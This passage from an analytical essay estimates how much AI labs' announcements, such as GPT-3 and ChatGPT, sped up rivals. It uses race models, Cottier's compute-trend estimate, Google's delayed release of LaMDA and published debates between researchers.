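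A rival's rate before the news therefore depends partly on whether it expects news. A laboratory that expects others to announce their successes can wait for the news, and it might do more of its own research if leaders routinely kept quiet. Its rate before an announcement is a fair starting point for estimating what would have happened if the leader had unexpectedly stayed silent once, but it would exaggerate how much slower the rival would be if secrecy were normal in the industry.

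Keller and colleagues leave out some reasons to go first. In their model, one player's success takes nothing from the others, whereas in Awaya and Krishna's race the winner takes everything and firms invest too much. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), a later paper in the same line of research, discusses another reason, called the encouragement effect. A player may keep trying for longer than it would alone if its results could bring others back to the risky activity and it would benefit from what they did next. AI companies have some of each motive, since they want to be first but also build on one another's published work. It is therefore hard to say whether the prospect of news makes them try more or less.

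### Several rivals

With several rivals, a leader's silence delays the field less than the formula for one rival suggests, because the hazard rates of independent groups add. If three groups would each take 24 months on average, each has a rate of 0.5 a year and their combined rate is 1.5, so the first succeeds after eight months on average. If an announcement raises each group's rate to 2 a year, their combined rate is 6 and the first match arrives after two months on average. The news therefore brings the first match forward by six months, compared with 18 months in the formula for one rival.

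Even for a single rival, 18 months is correct only if the other groups would also have kept their successes secret. Suppose instead that the first of the three to succeed would have announced it, raising the other groups' rates to 2 a year. Without the leader's announcement, the first success would come after eight months on average. A given group has a one in three chance of being the one that succeeds; otherwise it hears the news then and needs another six months on average. Its average wait is therefore 8 + (2/3 × 6) = 12 months. The leader's announcement cuts that to six months, so it saves the group six months, not 18. With *n* similar groups, the acceleration is (1/*a* − 1/*b*)/*n*, both for each group and for the first match, so a demonstration matters much less when many others would soon have made the same one.

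Shared causes weaken this result. Suppose each group's 24 months consist of 12 months waiting for the same cheaper chips and then an average of 12 months of independent work. Because all the groups wait the same 12 months, the first success comes after an average of 12 + 4 = 16 months instead of eight. News of the leader's success also can't shorten the wait for the chips.

Groups that watch one another fail also lose confidence faster. Suppose two groups start at 50% confidence and work on the same approach for two years without success, and each would have announced a success immediately. Under Song and Zhao's formula, their confidence falls to 12%, compared with 27% for a group that knows only of its own failure. Hussain concludes that more rivals mean more research at first and less in the long run. Adding up the rates can therefore give too early a date for when someone else would have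 succeeded, particularly after years of public failure.

### Where the model goes wrong

A demonstration can slow a rival down, in which case *b* is smaller than *a*. If the rate falls from 0.5 a year to 0.25, the average wait rises from 24 months to 48, and the acceleration is minus 24 months. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) gives an extreme example in which two firms would both lose money by racing all the way to the discovery, so even a tiny head start for one keeps the other out. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. An announcement that reveals an unexpectedly large gap could therefore make the follower ease off.

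A rival is less likely to give up completely in AI than in a patent race, since it can still sell the second-best chatbot. But it might rent the leader's model instead of training its own, or move its researchers to a problem where it has a better chance of being first, much as the beaten structural biologists turned to broader questions.

A leader can discourage rivals even if it doesn't announce its progress. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, a project is more likely to be completed if one firm works on it than if two do. With two firms, each quits too early for fear of having fallen behind. A rival might therefore have finished sooner with no leader than with a silent one.

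The formulas also treat the leader's success as independent of the rival's own hazard rate. But the leader may have succeeded because the problem had recently become easier for everyone, in which case the rival's rate would already be high. Suppose that, before the leader succeeds, an analyst puts the chance that the problem has become easy at 20%. Every group's hazard rate is 2 a year if it has and 0.2 a year if it is still hard. A rival's average wait would be six months in the easy case and 60 months in the hard case, so the analyst expects a wait of 49 months.

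Then the leader succeeds. Success on any given day was ten times as likely if the problem was easy, so the analyst should now put the chance that it is easy at 71%. The forecast for a rival that has heard nothing falls by 28 months, to 21 months, even though the leader's success has not helped that rival. Anyone who kept the old forecast as the counterfactual date would overestimate the acceleration by 28 months.

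## GPT-3: estimating from the date researchers expected

If the people in a field expect a result in 2021 and a company shows it in 2020, the company was about a year early. That year can be the starting point for estimating how much the company sped up its rivals. A researcher first estimates when the result would have arrived, using only trends and opinions that predate it, and then estimates how much of the time gained the company passed on to its rivals.

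Ben Cottier applied this method to GPT-3 in late 2022 as part of the Rethink Priorities case studies, for which he examined nine large language models in detail. The GPT-3 case covers 2020 to 2022, when few organisations could train a model of that size and most of them still published their methods.

### When GPT-3 was due

Cottier measured progress by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI had estimated training compute for many earlier systems, so Cottier could leave GPT-3 out of the data and extend the trend to see when training compute would have reached GPT-3's level.

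The answer depended on which systems he included. The trend for language models since the start of the deep learning era put GPT-3's level of compute 17 months after May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out. A steeper trend through recent language models gave nine months. Three trends that weren't limited to language models gave 22, 33 and 75 months, and the last of these would have put GPT-3 in 2026. Cottier gave each a weight:

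(0.4 × 17) + (0.2 × 9) + (0.1 × 22) + (0.2 × 33) + (0.1 × 75) = 24.9 months

That is June 2022. But most of these trends describe typical systems, and GPT-3 was a record-breaking one. Cottier noticed that language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend for their date, so he also checked when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The answer was late July 2020, only two months after the paper. He gave this method the most weight because he considered it closer to what he wanted to know, though less rigorous.

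Cottier's third source was a researcher at an AI safety laboratory who had trained large language models. The researcher said GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to move in its direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Cottier inferred an expected date of May 2021 from this.

| Basis | Expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
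| Compute trend | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 months |
| Trend adjusted for leading systems | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 month |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 months |
| Weighted total | April 2021 | 11 | 100% | 10.9 months |

GPT-3 therefore arrived about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier also gives the interval as October 2020 to October 2022, but the later year is probably a mistake, since 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021.

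### How much the eleven months can bear

Two of the three inputs, 25 months and two months, lie outside the 90% interval for the total. They differ because the 25-month figure is mostly about when an ordinary system would have used as much compute as GPT-3, while the two-month figure is about when a leading system would have. Their average doesn't answer either question. Cottier considers the second question more relevant, and a reader who agrees could reasonably say that GPT-3 was only two months early.

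The slowest trend also has more influence than it should. It has only 3% of the weight, but removing it lowers the total from 11 months to about nine. Cottier himself left it out when he measured how far the trends disagreed.

The interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, Cottier put about ten months on either side of each estimate, which is one standard deviation of the four remaining trend results. In a normal distribution, that covers about 68% of cases, and covering 90% would take more than 16 months on either side. Second, Cottier combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrinks the ten months to six and gives the published range. But the first two estimates use the same data and trend line, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Cottier acknowledges this and says the interval should probably be wider. If the errors were perfectly correlated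 and each estimate had a true 90% range, GPT-3 could have been anywhere from nearly six months late to 27 months early.

The researcher's remark is about how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories, which is what the estimate is meant to find out, and not about when anyone expected GPT-3. Cottier acknowledges this. Dropping the remark would change the result little, because the other two estimates alone give 10.6 months. But since the remark isn't about expectations, the figure contains no direct evidence of what researchers expected in early 2020. Cottier reconstructed the "expected date" two years later by reading a chart by eye.

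Compute may also be the wrong thing to forecast. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes GPT-3's training as an order of magnitude beyond earlier work. But Epoch estimates that Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, took 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, more than a third of GPT-3's total. If that estimate is right, Google had already used compute on nearly the same scale four months before the GPT-3 paper. Google had not, however, shown a model that could pick up a wide range of new tasks from a few examples. A compute trend can't capture how surprising that ability was, and the surprise may have mattered most to rivals.

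### From eleven months to six

Cottier separately estimated how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models. His best guess was six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

The 11 months measure how far OpenAI was ahead of the date expected for the field as a whole, while the six months measure how much GPT-3 sped up rivals. Either can be large while the other is zero. If DeepMind had already booked the chips for a training run in November 2020, GPT-3 saved it no time, however early GPT-3 was. GPT-3 could also have arrived exactly when the trend predicted and still have saved a rival two years, if the rival's managers didn't believe in the trend and wouldn't otherwise have paid for the next step. The time rivals save is therefore not a fixed fraction of how early a result arrives.

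Cottier adjusted the 11-month figure by judgment. He lowered it partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but that she didn't think its size and performance had surprised leading researchers. He also thought the trends didn't fully reflect how much interest in such models had grown since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published a model called BERT. He then widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning. Widening it was sensible, but his lack of information about those plans is the main weakness of the estimate, since the answer largely depends on them.

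He used the same six months to estimate how long anyone else would have taken to produce a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published. Six months from May 2020 is November 2020, but DeepMind, which knew about GPT-3, did not finish its own model until December. The figure makes more sense as a delay added to DeepMind's actual date, which gives a counterfactual date of about June 2021.

### What happened at DeepMind

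DeepMind's model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Rae and colleagues trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's own chips, so the observed lag from the GPT-3 paper is about seven months. Outsiders would have estimated more than 18 months, because DeepMind did not announce the model until 8 December 2021, in a post by Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), *Language modelling at scale*.

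The best evidence about what would have happened without GPT-3 comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last author of the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019. They wanted the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

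According to this testimony, DeepMind did not start from nothing in May 2020, so the acceleration was probably not several years. The news also changed something inside the company, so the acceleration probably wasn't zero either. Irving did not say how many months the push saved, or whether it meant more chips, more staff or a manager's approval. He is also one person remembering events from about two years earlier.

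The dates alone would not have settled even this much. DeepMind began training Gopher about five months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's later project to replicate GPT-3, called OPT-175B, took 78 days to produce a trained model, including 33 days of training. Meta had better chips and tools by then, but its speed suggests that a rich company could have started after the GPT-3 paper and been training by November. Gopher's date is therefore consistent with GPT-3 having caused the project or only encouraged it. Rae and colleagues also date their collection of training text to November 2020, so at least one essential part of the project was unfinished when the GPT-3 paper came out.

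The idea behind GPT-3 was that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as the model grows. According to Rae and colleagues, two groups found this independently, although they studied different types of network. OpenAI published its version, known as scaling laws, in January 2020. GPT-3 then showed that spending millions of dollars on the idea could produce a useful model. Turc thought Google had the resources to reach the same scale before OpenAI did, but she couldn't tell whether it would have made this a priority.

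Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a loose collective that tried to replicate GPT-3, remembered more resistance to scaling than Turc did. In an interview for Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, he said that before GPT-3 people widely considered scaling silly and not what real researchers did. The news could have saved DeepMind far more than six months if its managers shared that view, but very little if they thought as Turc did.

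### When the rivals found out

Estimating GPT-3's effect on rivals requires a date on which they learned of it, and there are several candidates. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and could have published four months sooner than it did. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had deliberately delayed the paper, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards general AI. The wait was tense because another laboratory might have published first.

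OpenAI also tried to make the paper dull by filling it with graphs and analysis, giving little prominence to samples of the model's writing and publishing no accompanying blog post. For six weeks after 28 May, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak.

The publicity came from the programming interface, which let outside developers send text to GPT-3 and get replies. OpenAI opened it to early users in June 2020. Searches for GPT-3 rose sharply after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from the middle of that month and found that the most popular came from users showing that GPT-3 could write working computer code. The wider public, at least, responded to the demonstrations rather than to the published result.

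If DeepMind's managers also responded to the July publicity, they had less than four months to act before Gopher's training began, so the publicity is unlikely to have sped up that run by much. If they responded to the paper, they had about five months. But they may have known about GPT-3 before the paper came out. Researchers at leading laboratories told Cottier that news of unpublished work sometimes reaches their peers elsewhere. Researchers also change employers, as Irving did when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and they bring a sense of what their old employer believes in, even if they reveal nothing confidential. Cottier could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity had produced the six months, and Irving did not make clear which of them he meant by "GPT-3".

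If news of GPT-3 leaked early, this method would understate the effect of the whole project. Researchers who had heard rumours in the winter would already have expected something like GPT-3, so the paper would have surprised them less. Rivals' plans in early 2020 would also already have included some of GPT-3's influence. Comparing their plans from before and after May might still give the right estimate for the effect of the paper.

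The months of silence provide a small natural experiment, but the result is hard to interpret. No other laboratory published an equivalent model during that time, or for a year after the paper, until the Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA. Cottier takes this as evidence that nobody else was close. He thinks it less than 50% likely that a laboratory had a similar model in May 2020 and held it back to do something more original, because nothing of the kind came out within six months. But DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, so the absence of a paper is weak evidence that a laboratory has no model.

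### Chips and engineers

A good objection to putting so much weight on news is that most followers knew all about GPT-3 and still could not build it, because they lacked the computing power and the engineers. Cottier agrees that these were the two largest obstacles. He estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a typical project of this kind. He says nobody needed a major new idea to follow GPT-3 once the paper was out.

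EleutherAI is the clearest example. By December 2020 it was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size, because Google's free computing programme for researchers could not provide enough chips. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy chips and let EleutherAI train on them. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that a global shortage was delaying the chips. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, about a ninth of the size of GPT-3.

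GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, had been easier to replicate. Outsiders released comparable models within four to seven months of its announcement, and two graduate students built one of them with donated compute. The first openly available model in GPT-3's class, Meta's OPT-175B, took two years, and Cottier later accepted that it was probably much weaker than GPT-3. GPT-3 needed around a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. Publicity doesn't explain the longer delay, because both originals were famous.

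The objection limits the claim more than it refutes it. It is weaker for DeepMind and Google, the only companies to which Cottier applies the six months, because they already had the chips and engineers. The news of GPT-3 probably greatly affected when EleutherAI started, since a group can't set out to replicate a model it has never heard of, but when it finished depended mostly on the supply of chips. EleutherAI's long lag is compatible with a large acceleration, because without GPT-3 the project might not have existed.

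Cottier's other guesses suggest that the help a rival needs depends on what it already has. He thinks that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have saved about two months and Meta only two weeks. He guesses that just knowing about GPT-3 saved six months for DeepMind and Google, which were at least as well equipped as Meta. These are one person's guesses about different companies, so the comparison is loose, but they fit the idea that a rich laboratory's main problem was deciding to build the model.

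### Forecasts made beforehand

Nobody appears to have repeated or revised either estimate since. Cottier updated other parts of his study in early 2023, including his assessment of OPT-175B and his view of what it costs to run such models, but he didn't change the estimates of 11 months and six months. Both come from one researcher, who never claimed much confidence in them.

Forecasts recorded before a release would remove some of the guesswork. The compute figures for the trend came from a database compiled after GPT-3 became famous, and Cottier chose his trends and weights knowing when GPT-3 had arrived. If researchers had written down in early 2020 when they expected a model to perform well on a list of language tasks given only a few examples, we wouldn't have to infer the expected date from compute. The list would also have defined what counted as a match, and the range of the researchers'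 dates would have reflected the uncertainty better than the spread between trend lines.

Even a perfect forecast of that kind would only measure the surprise. To measure the acceleration, the forecasters would need to answer two questions about a named rival:

- If OpenAI has built the model and announces it in May, when will DeepMind have one?
- If OpenAI has built the model and says nothing for two years, when will DeepMind have one?

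The difference between the answers is the forecasters' estimate of the acceleration in the no-announcement case. Both questions assume that OpenAI has succeeded, so the difference excludes what forecasters would learn from the success about how easy the problem was. Comparing forecasts from the day before and the day after an announcement would mix that information with the acceleration.

Nobody could check the difference itself, but many releases would show how well the forecasters predicted rivals' dates in the situations that did occur, and whether they tended to be too early or too late. The most useful forecasts would come from the rivals' own staff, who know what their employer has already approved. They would have to make them confidentially, before they heard rumours of the new system.

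## ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA: having a system and releasing it

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google, its closest rival, had already built a similar model and had been testing chatbots internally for years. The main thing to estimate is therefore when Google would have released its own chatbot if OpenAI had not gone first. This differs from GPT-3, where the hard part was guessing when a rival would have built a similar model.

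### What Google had by November 2022

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a side project that became a chatbot called Meena. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023) reports that the team wanted to let outsiders use the chatbot, if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, said the leaders thought Meena fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. The public first heard of Meena through a research paper in January 2020.

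Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer (the network design behind most large language models), joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to open a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not allow the demo. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but did not promise to release the chatbot, and they resigned late that year. Their own company, Character, released chatbots in 2022.

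Google moved somewhat closer to a release that year. At its conference in May 2022 it presented AI Test Kitchen, which PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet* describes as a public-facing version of LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had also considered releasing a version of the chatbot at the conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside Google. Elizabeth Reid, the vice-president in charge of search, said Google had been internally demonstrating search products with generated answers since early 2022.

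Two other laboratories also had much of what they needed. DeepMind, which Google owns, had had Gopher since December 2020. It also employed Geoffrey Irving, who had led early work at OpenAI on training language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like those they rated highly. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), by Paul Christiano, who took over Irving's team, recounts Irving's role. Anthropic, where many staff came from OpenAI, was also using RLHF already.

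### From "code red" to Bard

In December 2022 Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The New York Times first reported this, and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* repeats its report that Pichai redirected several teams to speed up AI development.

CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) quotes an internal memo that is better evidence, because someone at Google wrote it at the time for colleagues. In it, Google told staff that "as a result of ChatGPT" the LaMDA team was to prioritize a response over other projects in the short term, and warned some employees to stop attending certain unrelated meetings. The memo shows that ChatGPT changed what Google's engineers were working on, but not how long they would have taken otherwise.

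By late January, Google employees were testing a LaMDA-based chatbot called Apprentice Bard and a search page that could answer questions in prose. Testers noticed that the chatbot's answers had become more advanced in the preceding weeks. Staff also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT on selected prompts. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers come in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT counted five. ChatGPT wrote a longer and more detailed film scene. A few selected examples aren't enough to rank the two systems, but they suggest that LaMDA was at least comparable to ChatGPT for some kinds of conversation.

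Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. At first only "trusted testers" could use it, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. The public got access in late March, so the observed lag between the two public releases was a little under four months.

Some of Google's hurry may have come from Microsoft. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT but Microsoft had still put an OpenAI model into Bing, Google might have come under similar pressure a little later. An estimate of ChatGPT's effect should leave out any hurry that Microsoft would have caused anyway.

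### What the witnesses could know

Three people who were at Google before ChatGPT, all of whom have reputations at stake, have since said that the company had the technology and held it back.

Pichai said on a podcast in April 2026 that Google had conceived the product that ChatGPT became. According to PPC Land, he called the internal version of LaMDA "a lot more toxic" and said that Google may have had a higher bar for quality. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that he also thought the model had not had enough RLHF. Pichai is Google's chief executive, so he has an interest in an account that credits the company with both the invention and the restraint.

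In an October 2023 interview that Kantrowitz introduces in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade gave a less flattering reason, saying that worries about public relations had held the chatbot back. Google's leaders remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. But he stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so he probably had no first-hand knowledge of what Google was planning two years later.

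Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a vice-president at Google and tried to get LaMDA released. In ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he recalls that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics", who thought the chatbot would never be safe or would damage the search business. ITPro describes him as still working at Google when ChatGPT came out, but also says he had co-founded Inflection AI several months earlier, so his inside knowledge probably also ends before the autumn of 2022. The story makes him look far-sighted, and he now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor of Google.

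The witnesses agree that Google had a working chatbot and chose not to release it widely. Events before ChatGPT support their account, particularly the resignations of De Freitas and Shazeer. The two had pushed hardest for a release and gave up on it a year before ChatGPT came out, so its success could not have influenced their decision.

Accounts differ on whether Google would have launched its chatbot soon if ChatGPT had not come out. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Nemade thinks Google would have kept waiting. Pichai is the only one of them who was certainly in a position to know the plans in November 2022, but he also has the most to gain from saying that a launch was close.

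Google's statements in the winter after ChatGPT's release help explain why it had waited. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told employees that Google was moving more conservatively than a small startup because it ran a greater "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information. A spokesman told reporters that a research prototype was a long way from a reliable product. Yet Google also said it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Bard still ran on LaMDA, and its preview in February contained factual errors. Within months, Google had accepted faults that it previously treated as a reason to wait, so poor quality can't be the whole reason for the earlier delay.

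By then, though, Google was explaining why it had fallen behind, so a launch schedule written before 30 November 2022 would be stronger evidence than all of those statements.

### Two effects of very different size

Google demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not greatly speed up Google's technical capability. If a "match" means a program that can hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, Google had one first, so ChatGPT did not speed it up at all.

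By the stricter standard of matching ChatGPT as a finished product, its release may have had some effect on Google. In the New York Times interview *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, shortly after Bard opened to the public, Pichai said that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He also said that Bard would soon switch from LaMDA to a more powerful model, PaLM. Google evidently had not yet matched ChatGPT as a product, even though it had a stronger model available.

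If Pichai is right that LaMDA lacked enough RLHF, Google also had some training left to do. It was already using human judgments in another way. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a newsletter article about Lemoine's claims, explains that LaMDA gave the reply with the highest rating and that Google had trained it to imitate searches made by hired workers. OpenAI had also published its human-feedback methods before ChatGPT. Google could have improved LaMDA without seeing ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success gave it a stronger reason to do so, which could plausibly have saved it some months of polishing, though probably not years.

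The same history is only weak evidence against ChatGPT having a large effect on when Google released its chatbot, because a company can release a finished chatbot within a week or keep it internal for a decade. If anything, Google's long wait makes a large effect more likely, because it shows that something other than the technology was delaying the release.

To apply the timing model roughly, suppose that Google had a constant chance of releasing LaMDA each month, with an average wait of six months. The probability of no release in the 18 months between Pichai's demonstration and ChatGPT would then be e^(−18/6), or about 5%. Anyone who thinks Google was about six months from a release in November 2022 therefore has to believe that it had recently become more willing to release. AI Test Kitchen and the internal search demonstrations are some evidence of that, but Dean's caution, even after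 ChatGPT, is evidence against it.

Google mainly learned about demand from ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later admitted that Google hadn't expected OpenAI to launch so early without first fixing the defects, according to ChannelNews' *MWC*. The public embraced ChatGPT anyway. Google's engineers could have measured how often LaMDA made things up, but they could hardly have learned in private how many millions of people would tolerate such errors. Pichai's remark at the Salesforce conference that "the window had shifted" fits this explanation.

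Character, a company founded by the two people most closely associated with LaMDA, had released its chatbots earlier in 2022, and they don't seem to have caused similar alarm at Google. This suggests Google reacted to the size of the public response to ChatGPT, not just to the existence of a public chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because Character offered role-play with famous figures, which threatened Google's search business much less than a program that answers questions.

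How much ChatGPT sped up Google depends on whether Pichai or Nemade is right. If Pichai's "few months" means four, Google would have launched in late March 2023 without ChatGPT, which is when it opened Bard, so the acceleration is zero. This is hard to reconcile with a memo that pulled engineers off other projects. Perhaps he meant that Google would have launched a better chatbot than Bard at about that time, in which case ChatGPT made Google release a worse product at about the same time. If Nemade is right, Google would have waited until a competitor forced it to launch, and the acceleration depends on how soon that would have happened. OpenAI might have done it with GPT-4, the stronger model it released in March 2023.

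Google's earlier work is also weak evidence about how much companies would have spent on AI without ChatGPT. Bove reported that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, but investors and managers had reasons besides ChatGPT to put money into AI. Whether they would have spent as much without it depends on what they believed the public would buy, and they could learn little about that from LaMDA because few people outside Google could use it.

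### Guesses from one week to seven years

Several people have tried to estimate the size of the effect, including Christiano and one of his critics in the comments under his post about RLHF. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021 and was defending that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. His main opponent, whom he calls Oliver, argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

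Christiano first called this figure unreasonable. He said ChatGPT had such an impact because people had failed to notice how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought a better question was how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

Oliver and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Oliver was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including other effects, he estimated that the release brought general AI forward by one to four weeks.

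Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the additional money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as important. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from Oliver's worry about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

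Two other guesses appear in the comments under a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). One commenter thought Google and others were probably only about six months from their own releases. Another guessed that a system like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on enlarging GPT-2 into GPT-3 and on RLHF. The second commenter called the range "just my eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates.

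| Who | What happens differently | Whose date, and for what | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | Anyone's general AI | 1–4 weeks later |
| Oliver, replying to Christiano | OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | Anyone's general AI | 8–16 weeks later |
| Pichai, as reported by NDTV | OpenAI doesn't go first | Google's public chatbot | "A few months" away |
| Commenter on Critch's post | OpenAI doesn't release its products | Google's and others' products | About 6 months away |
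| Another commenter on Critch's post | OpenAI never bets on scaling and RLHF | Anyone's system like ChatGPT | 3–7 years later |

The longest guess in the table is 365 times the shortest, but most of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The six-month guess is about when Google would have launched without ChatGPT, not how much ChatGPT sped it up. If the commenter was counting from ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched at the end of May 2023. It actually opened Bard in late March, so by this guess ChatGPT sped it up by about two months. May would have been a natural time to launch, because Google had shown LaMDA at its conference in May 2021 and, if Lemoine is right, had considered a release there in 2022.

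A saving of two months on a chatbot is compatible with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for general AI, because getting a product earlier may not bring general AI much closer. Only the first two rows of the table contain estimates of the same quantity. Their midpoints are 2.5 and 12 weeks, so they differ by a factor of about five.

The figure of three to seven years applies to the no-leader case, or something close to it, because the commenter removes years of OpenAI's earlier work as well as the release. The choice of case also affects whether Anthropic's use of RLHF is evidence that others would have developed it. Oliver did not want to count it, because so many of Anthropic's people had come from OpenAI. That is a good reason to exclude Anthropic from the no-leader case, but not from the no-announcement case, in which those people have already left OpenAI and know how to do the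 work.

Google's record makes the upper end of the commenter's range hard to believe. Seven years from ChatGPT's release would put the first comparable system in late 2029, but Google had trained Meena at nearly GPT-3's scale before GPT-3 came out. LaMDA followed within about a year and a half. GPT-3 may have encouraged Google to make LaMDA larger, so LaMDA isn't fully independent of OpenAI's work, but Meena can't have depended on GPT-3. Three years is easier to defend if a "ChatGPT-like" system has to be one that a company offers to the public, because Google was reluctant to release its systems.

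### Fundamentals or single decisions

Christiano and Oliver still disagree somewhat when they address the same question. Christiano told Oliver that he tends to think fundamentals, such as computing power and the general state of research, matter more, while Oliver sees events as "more contingent and random". Christiano believed someone was bound to develop RLHF eventually, but Oliver had not seen any capabilities lab set it up independently of OpenAI's people.

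The commenter who guessed three to seven years illustrates the dispute with two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, general AI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, so OpenAI's releases make chatbots arrive sooner but don't change when general AI arrives. In the other, general AI arrives after researchers have taken a series of steps, such as inventing the Transformer, developing RLHF and daring to build a model as large as GPT-3. Taking one of these steps three years early can bring general AI forward by up to three years. The commenter thinks the real world is closer to the second.

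Christiano also objected that people credit too many single events with huge effects. OpenAI's founding, Google's decision not to scale up aggressively and Microsoft's willingness to invest can't each explain most of the variation in AI investment. He later pointed out that independent causes can each have a larger effect than this argument suggests, because their variances add up to the total variance. Suppose the standard deviation of AI investment was $100 billion, meaning it could easily have been that much higher or lower. A hundred independent causes could then each have shifted it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other events mattered just as much.

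LaMDA's history supports Christiano's view about capability and Oliver's view about release. By 2022, several well-funded groups had the methods and computing power to build a good chatbot, so no single decision at OpenAI was likely to delay the technology for long. But a few Google executives decided whether the public could use the company's chatbot. They had refused to release it several times, then changed their minds within weeks of ChatGPT's success.

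## Reasoning models before and after OpenAI's o1: reading dated records

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and three rivals showed similar models within 100 days. The hard part is therefore working out what those rivals had already started, whereas with ChatGPT it was guessing when Google would have released a system it already had. Papers, press reports and later testimony date many of the steps, but few of them explain why a company acted when it did.

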